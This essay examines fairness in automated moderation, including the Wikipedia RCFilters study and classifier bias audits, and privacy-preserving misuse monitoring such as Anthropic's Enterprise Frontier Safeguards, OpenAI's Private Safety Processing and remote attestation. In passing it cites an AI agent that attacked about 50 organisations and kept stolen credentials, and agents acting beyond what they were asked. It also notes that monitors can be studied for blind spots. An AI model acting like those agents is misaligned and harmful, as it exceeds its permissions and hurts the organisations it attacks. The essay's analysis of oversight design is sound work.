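RCFilters flags an edit when its score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.300, it flags an edit scoring 0.301 but not one scoring 0.299, though the two are almost equally likely to be damaging. If patrollers undo far more of the edits just above the threshold, the flag is probably the reason. The researchers used edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold, and allowed for the gradual rise in reverts as scores increase. They counted an edit as reverted if another person undid it within 48 hours.

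The table gives their estimates for two of the three flags they studied.

| Flag | Groups compared | Reverted without a flag | Reverted with a flag | Change in the gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | No account / account | 13.5% / 4.6% | 19.2% / 14.3% | 8.9 to 4.9 |
| Likely damaging | No account / account | 33.5% / 15.5% | 50.2% / 44.5% | 18.0 to 5.7 |
| Maybe damaging | No user page / user page | 5.6% / 4.0% | 18.1% / 7.4% | 1.6 to 10.7 |

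Without a flag, patrollers reverted unregistered editors' work two or three times as often as registered editors' work with similar scores. The flags narrowed that gap considerably because patrollers reverted more edits by registered editors, without becoming more lenient towards anyone. The third flag, "very likely damaging", had a slightly larger effect on unregistered editors, but the researchers trust this result less because bots on some Wikipedias revert edits at that threshold.

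By contrast, patrollers treated registered editors with and without user pages almost alike until a "maybe damaging" flag appeared, and then they reverted far more edits by people without user pages. The researchers found no clear difference at the two higher thresholds, but they had little chance of finding one, since people with user pages had made only 687 of the roughly 394,000 edits near the highest threshold.

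ORES is biased against unregistered editors and, less strongly, against editors without user pages. If this bias alone determined the flags' effect, they should have hurt unregistered editors more than those without user pages. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that patrollers were already so suspicious of unregistered editors that the flags improved their treatment despite the bias. Editors without user pages may not have faced much suspicion before the flags, so for them the flags mainly added the program's bias.

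The researchers also looked at whether the reverts were justified, counting a revert as controversial if a third editor undid it. For unregistered editors, a "likely damaging" flag reduced the share of controversial reverts from 3.1% to 2.8%, and a "very likely damaging" flag reduced it from 3.3% to 2.9%. They detected no effect for people without user pages. The drop for unregistered editors may not mean that reverts became more accurate, because the measure excludes mistakes that nobody notices, and a third editor who sees the flag may be less willing to restore the edit.

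The RCFilters study is the best evidence here that an algorithm can reduce unfair treatment, and it counts against the view that automation always makes bias worse. But RCFilters flagged particular edits, so the study doesn't show what would have happened if it had flagged people for their past behaviour. The study also couldn't compare overall fairness before and after the tool was introduced.

### Finding and correcting unfair records

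A service can start by measuring its errors separately for each group, which takes a large sample. With 1,000 harmless messages per group, false-positive rates of 1% and 2% would give about 10 and 20 mistakes, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in roughly one test in 15. With 5,000 messages per group, the same rates would give about 50 and 100 mistakes, a difference that chance alone would hardly ever produce.

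The service also needs to know which group each user belongs to, which may mean collecting or guessing sensitive facts. Tests with matched sentences, like those by Kim and colleagues and by Wang and Song, avoid this because the dialect or the group is part of the test sentence. These tests show how a classifier behaves but not what moderators do with its scores. The Wikipedia results suggest that a service should check both, and TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring the fairness of final decisions.

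It can even be hard to tell which flags on reclaimed slurs were mistakes. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 members of the affected communities to label posts containing three slurs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everybody agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. It was only 0.06 for the n-word, and 0.15 and 0.21 for the other two. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026), a larger project, reports 0.16 for English posts, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.60 for Italian. The Italian figure shows that people can agree reasonably well. Biographies of the people posting, available for the Italian and Spanish posts but not the English ones, may have helped, though the languages and annotators also differed. Where community members are evenly divided about a post, a service would do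 better not to give its author a strike.

Some biases are fairly easy to reduce once a service has found them. Kim and colleagues reduced the gap by retraining a filter on equal amounts of text in each dialect. Examples of some dialects are scarce, but showing the filter the available ones more often during training gave most of the benefit.

Changing the instructions works less reliably. When Chance and Chang told the ShieldGemma system that reclaimed language was allowed, its average estimate of the probability that a reclaimed post broke the rules fell by 13 percentage points. Its estimate for hateful posts also fell, by six points, a drawback that an audit counting only false positives would have missed. Wang and Song gave their models a definition of hate speech that explicitly covered sex, but the models still missed more hate against women.

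A service can check its existing records by having people review a random sample of past flags from each group without seeing the sender's history. In the example of the two users, 45% of the first user's flags would turn out to be correct (8 of 17.9), compared with 29% of the second user's (8 of 27.8). The reviewers must understand the dialect, or they will repeat the classifier's mistakes.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged messages helps find violations by people nobody suspects. Ensign and colleagues note that an officer who chose an area at random each day would learn the true crime rates. But if one message in 500 breaks a rule, reviewers will find only about two violations in a random sample of 1,000. A service can use such a sample to compare large groups, but it won't learn much about any one person.

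Appeals put the work of correcting mistakes on the people who suffer most from them. If the second user appeals against a tenth of the 19.8 false entries and wins every time, about 18 remain. The second user would have to overturn half of the original 19.8 to match the first user's total. Haimson and colleagues cite reports that platforms often gave marginalised people a vague explanation for a removal or none at all, which makes it hard to argue a case even where the law guarantees a right to complain. Newcomers who leave after their first removal are unlikely to appeal.

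When an appeal succeeds, the service should delete the strike and undo what followed from it. In the example, the second user's earlier false entries lowered the threshold, which led to about ten additional false entries in the next thousand messages. Deleting only the original strikes would leave those ten in place. If the service has kept the scores, it can find every message that it flagged only because of the lower threshold and judge those messages again.

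Keeping such messages off the record from the start would be simpler. A service that lowers someone's threshold could still send the extra flagged messages to a reviewer, but add to the record only messages that reach the ordinary threshold. The second user's total would then stay at 27.8 per thousand messages instead of rising to 37.7. The remaining gap between 27.8 and 17.9 comes from the classifier's errors, so closing it would take a better classifier or reviewers who can read what the second user writes.

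## Whether patterns can be found without the provider reading stored histories

A reviewer can correct a mistaken flag only if somebody still has the message that triggered it. A company that deletes every message immediately protects its users' privacy but can't check its flags or compare conversations. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI argued in public about how much a provider has to keep. Both then built systems in which software analyses a business customer's stored conversations but the provider's staff can't normally read them.

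### Thirty days of prompts

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that all prompts sent to its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and all their replies be stored for 30 days. The rule applied even to businesses with zero data retention agreements. Anthropic introduced it because, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, large espionage or extortion campaigns may become visible only when classifiers compare many requests.

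By default, nobody on Anthropic's staff could read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag, and a log they couldn't alter recorded every access. Anthropic automatically deleted the text after 30 days unless the system had flagged it or the law required Anthropic to keep it.

Many regulated businesses still objected. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so even a careful Anthropic reviewer might not be allowed to read them. A business that lets one more company store its data may also have to notify its own customers and change their contracts. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data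 logs* (2026), Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", but called it essential for stopping attacks that span several requests.

OpenAI agreed about the danger. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave the example of someone asking about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question could come from an ordinary engineer, but together they might be preparation for an attack. On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it said could find such patterns without ending zero data retention. On 1 September, twelve weeks after its own rule took effect, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. Eight people from a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks had helped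 decide who would hold the data and the keys, and when a human could look at the data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

Customers using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1 must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, as The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* points out, but they can now store it themselves. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the change. Anthropic gave up custody of the text and, for customers who choose fully automated review, the option of having its staff read it, but it still claims that detection needs a history.

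Both systems are now in use. Anthropic opened a public beta in late November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that customers can use it directly or through Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. OpenAI had promised to begin its rollout in September and publish a technical white paper. Its current guide for business developers lists Private Safety Processing among the available controls and refers readers to the paper.

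While it built the new system, Anthropic let some eligible businesses use Fable 5 with ordinary zero data retention, even though it had just called retention essential. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the exception applies only to customers' own internal applications, the real-time classifiers keep running, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement after misuse. Anthropic apparently judged that a few months without cross-session checks was an acceptable risk with customers it had selected, not that the checks were unnecessary.

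### How the two designs work

When a bank employee, for example, asks Claude a question under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the question goes to a server that runs Claude, because the model has to process it to answer. A copy of the exchange then goes to the bank's cloud account, encrypted with the bank's key. Anthropic's *API and data retention* calls this copy "Sealed Safety Data". Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep another copy once the transfer is complete.

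Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen an employee's login. If it finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or replies. The bank's security team retrieves the case, finds the original conversations in its own storage and decides what happened. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stays in that provider's environment.

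Private Safety Processing begins similarly, with the text in storage that the customer controls. The main difference is that after a flag, the customer receives the full alert while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who thinks OpenAI got it wrong can investigate in its own systems and choose to share the relevant text in an appeal.

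| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing with zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the stored text sits | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's cloud account | In storage the customer controls |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider's staff can see after a flag | The text, through controlled access | No text | Category and severity, no text |
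| Who looks into the flag | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, while OpenAI decides on enforcement |

The Anthropic column describes a customer who has turned on three separate options: customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review. A business that moves its logs into its own account but leaves human review on may not have shut Anthropic's reviewers out. Some features also fall outside the arrangement. For example, files uploaded through Anthropic's file service are subject to the ordinary retention rules, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the system to block such requests. A bank could therefore believe that Anthropic stores nothing while one of the bank's programs sends files that Anthropic keeps.

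OpenAI has two further arrangements that depart more openly from zero retention. It can tell a customer in writing that a particular model is no longer available on the old terms. Under "Private Retention", it then keeps the text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and people don't review it unless the law requires them to. That exception suggests that there is some way to read the text. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI uses only to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep messages that its classifiers flag and have people read them.

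With Safety Retention, OpenAI concedes that it still expects to need readable text in some cases. But it limits the reading to flagged content from selected customers, whereas an archive of everybody's messages has no such limit. American law also requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so the company keeps flagged images for manual review whatever arrangement the customer has.

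### What "zero retention" now means

Under both designs, a program repeatedly goes through the whole conversation and combines what it finds across days. Under European law this can still count as profiling, even if the provider's staff can't read the conversation. People told that staff can't read it can easily take this to mean that nobody analyses it.

Anthropic's documentation openly states that under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, "not stored" now means not stored *by Anthropic*. In *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, Popular AI (2026) had already objected in August that moving a compulsory copy elsewhere does not eliminate it.

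The difference matters most to people who are not party to the contract. An employee may have asked Claude about a medical condition or a quarrel with a manager. The new form of zero retention requires the employer to keep an archive of these conversations, which the old form did not, and the employer's security team may be the people the employee least wants to read them. Plenty of employers already log what their staff type, so for some people nothing will change. A court could also order the employer to produce the conversations, whereas OpenAI's zero-retention customers had nothing for the court to preserve in the New York Times case.

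The provider can also keep some information about the customer. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under ordinary zero data retention agreements, so that it can enforce its rules. A provider that stores a series of such results, or a series of alerts marked "cyber, high severity", has a record of the customer's conduct, including any errors in those results or alerts.

### Confidential computing and remote attestation

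Encrypting stored text protects it from a thief who copies the disk, but the monitoring program must decrypt the text to analyse it. Someone who controls the server could then, in principle, copy the decrypted text from the server's memory.

Confidential computing closes much of this gap. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that keeps the program's data encrypted in memory and inaccessible to everything else on the machine. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that this protection is supposed to hold even against a provider with full administrative access to the server. Apple uses this approach for AI tasks that are too demanding for a phone, and Meta uses it for AI features in WhatsApp.

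The customer also needs to know which program is running in there. Remote attestation provides the answer, typically in four steps:

1. The provider gives the customer, or an auditor, the approved version of the monitoring program. From it they compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code.
2. When the program starts, the chip computes the fingerprint of what it has actually loaded and signs it with a secret key built into the hardware.
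3. The customer's key server checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.
4. If they match, the key server releases the decryption key to that program. If the provider has added a line that copies messages elsewhere, the fingerprints differ and the key server refuses.

OpenAI didn't mention either technique in its August announcement. But Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the company's Private Stack team, presents both in his conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* as ways to run safety checks without routine human access. He also lists trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties.

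If a provider updates its classifier every week, somebody has to examine and approve 52 new fingerprints of the code a year. A customer who approves them automatically loses most of the protection. The provider also has good reason to keep the classifier secret from people who want to evade it, and a matching fingerprint gives little assurance to a customer who has never seen the code. An independent auditor could inspect each version and publish its fingerprint, but customers would then have to trust the auditor as well as the maker of the chip.

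The model that answers the user's question processes the same words before the monitoring program does. If that model runs on an ordinary server, staff who control the server could copy the prompt there, however well the monitor is sealed. A strong guarantee therefore has to cover every step from when the user sends the message to when the copy is deleted.

### What a customer can check

Without attestation, a bank can still see which files are in its own storage, examine the log of who opened them and withdraw the key. It can't see whether the provider made another copy while the model was answering, so it relies on the contract and on auditors for that.

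The bank also can't easily see what the software is looking for. If the provider widened its search from weapons and cyberattacks to, for example, signs that a customer planned to switch to a competitor, the software would open the same files at the same times, and the bank's access log would look the same. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, made the general point in August in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He thinks such systems are entirely feasible, since security teams have worked with derived signals for a generation, but that they are hard to verify.

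A technical white paper helps experts look for flaws in a design, but it can't prove that the servers follow the design or show that the monitoring works. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate, so we don't know whether these systems catch as much as Anthropic's reviewers could with 30 days of readable text. Pogorelec describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent attacked roughly 50 organisations and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. This is good evidence that harmful patterns cross sessions, but it doesn't establish whether a person at Anthropic had to read the sessions to find them.

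Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief is using a bank employee's login, or the bank's AI agent has started doing things nobody asked for, the bank's security team wants to know and can act faster than Anthropic could. The approach works badly when the customer is the offender, because a criminal group with a registered company and a cloud account is unlikely to investigate itself. OpenAI's design handles this case better in theory, because OpenAI receives a signal and can close the account. Anthropic doesn't specify in its announcement what, if anything, it learns about a flag, but it reduces the danger by choosing which organisations are eligible.

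Someone could also divide an operation between accounts at several organisations. Both companies say they want to detect coordination between accounts, but neither explains how its software would connect accounts whose text is in different customers' storage, encrypted with different keys. The software could compare the signals instead of the text, but it would have much less to compare.

### Correcting errors that the provider cannot see

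Imagine a security firm that tests its clients' defences with their permission. In one month the monitor raises 200 alerts about the firm's staff: 190 for authorised tests and ten for an employee who is misusing his access. A provider that sees only 200 alerts for "cyber, high severity" cannot tell the misuse from the authorised tests. If it suspends the firm, it stops the misuse but also a great deal of legitimate work.

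The firm can appeal by sharing the conversations, but then it gives up some privacy, and a law firm might not be allowed to share privileged documents. This is still better than compulsory retention, since the customer decides what to disclose and can leave out anything irrelevant. Gogia thinks zero retention moves the work of investigating to the customer without reducing it. A start-up with six employees, unlike a large bank, probably doesn't have people for that work.

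The provider also loses its usual way of improving a classifier. Roblox feeds its analysts' decisions back into Sentinel. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic, by contrast, does not use conversation content from Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to train models or classifiers. Customers could help by returning a verdict on each alert, without revealing any text. In the example, the provider would learn that 190 of 200 alerts were false, a precision of 5%, and that authorised testing was the cause.

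Missed cases are harder to count. If one request in 100,000 is part of something harmful, a customer who reads a random sample of 1,000 unflagged requests has at most about a 1% chance of finding even one. It would be more useful for an auditor to insert 500 invented sequences of suspicious requests into the traffic and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 400, its recall on those examples is 80%. The auditor could run the same test on the 30-day archive with human reviewers, which would settle much of the original dispute. The results would apply only to the kinds of misuse the auditor had thought of.

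### Cheaper limits

A small company may not want to run a key server. It has simpler ways to limit what anyone can read.

The simplest option is to keep text for less time. A seven-day window holds less than a quarter as much text as a 30-day window. But if two related requests arrive 20 days apart, only the 30-day window will contain both. Anthropic's help page explains why the company wants to compare requests over time, but not why it chose 30 days. Anthropic could test different windows on its past cases.

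Another option is to keep counts or labels and delete the text. Gogia observes that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some record, but that record can be small. In the earlier grooming example, the service needs only the number of personal questions a user has asked, so it can delete each question after counting it.

Counting questions fails when the evidence lies in their combination. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and the two questions in Houze's example are each only 1.1 times as common from attackers as from others. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.21, so the chance that a user who asks both is an attacker is still about 1 in 83,000. But suppose very few harmless people ask both questions *about the same company*, so that the pair is 500 times as common from attackers. The chance is then about 1 in 200. A stored label such as "security question: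 2" would miss this, because it doesn't record which company each question was about.

A short note like OpenAI's safety summaries could record a sender's past behaviour, but whoever writes the note must guess which details will matter later. The case for keeping the full text is therefore strongest where the danger depends on unpredictable combinations of details, as in a complicated cyberattack, and much weaker for insults.

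A service can also mask parts of the text before storing it. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that customers can run on their own computers to find and remove personal details. Masking would make a leak less harmful, but the Reddit study described earlier shows how much a language model can infer from the words that remain. A filter that replaced every name with the same placeholder would also hide whether two requests concerned the same person.

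The user's own device could do the checking and report only a pattern to the provider. This suits messaging apps, where the provider may never need to see the text. It protects privacy less with a chatbot, because the prompt has to reach the model anyway. Even then, the device could store the history so that the provider doesn't have to. However, people can tamper with software on their own devices, and can study it to learn what it misses.

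### Why consumers get less protection

None of this applies to people with ordinary accounts. Axios reports that Private Safety Processing doesn't cover OpenAI's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is for organisations. Anthropic's 30-day rule changed nothing for its consumer plans because Anthropic was already storing those conversations. OpenAI's European privacy policy allows it to monitor any submitted content to prevent illegal activity and misuse.

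Money is part of the explanation, since businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. A large bank has lawyers to negotiate the terms and can refuse to buy a model until they change, while someone with a monthly subscription can only cancel it.

There are also practical reasons. Most people have no cloud storage account to connect and no security team to review a flag. A business has signed a contract under its own name, but anyone can open a consumer account with a new email address. An alert sent only to the person it is about protects them from a stolen password, but it doesn't protect anyone else.

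For these reasons, providers can't copy the business version unchanged, but they should still offer consumers some protection, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, which are at least as private as most of what bank employees type. Apple and Meta already offer confidential computing to ordinary consumers. According to the LessWrong essay, OpenAI has described planned features that would make private conversations "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI".

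A consumer version would need some way to open the text in the worst cases. The police can't do much with a report that contains only "child safety, high severity", and a user in danger may need help from someone who has read what they wrote. The provider could keep conversations sealed for a short time and let the monitoring software unlock only the ones it flags. Two approved reviewers would have to agree before either could read them, and each opening would be recorded in a log that the reviewers couldn't alter. Anthropic already keeps such a log for its 30-day archive.
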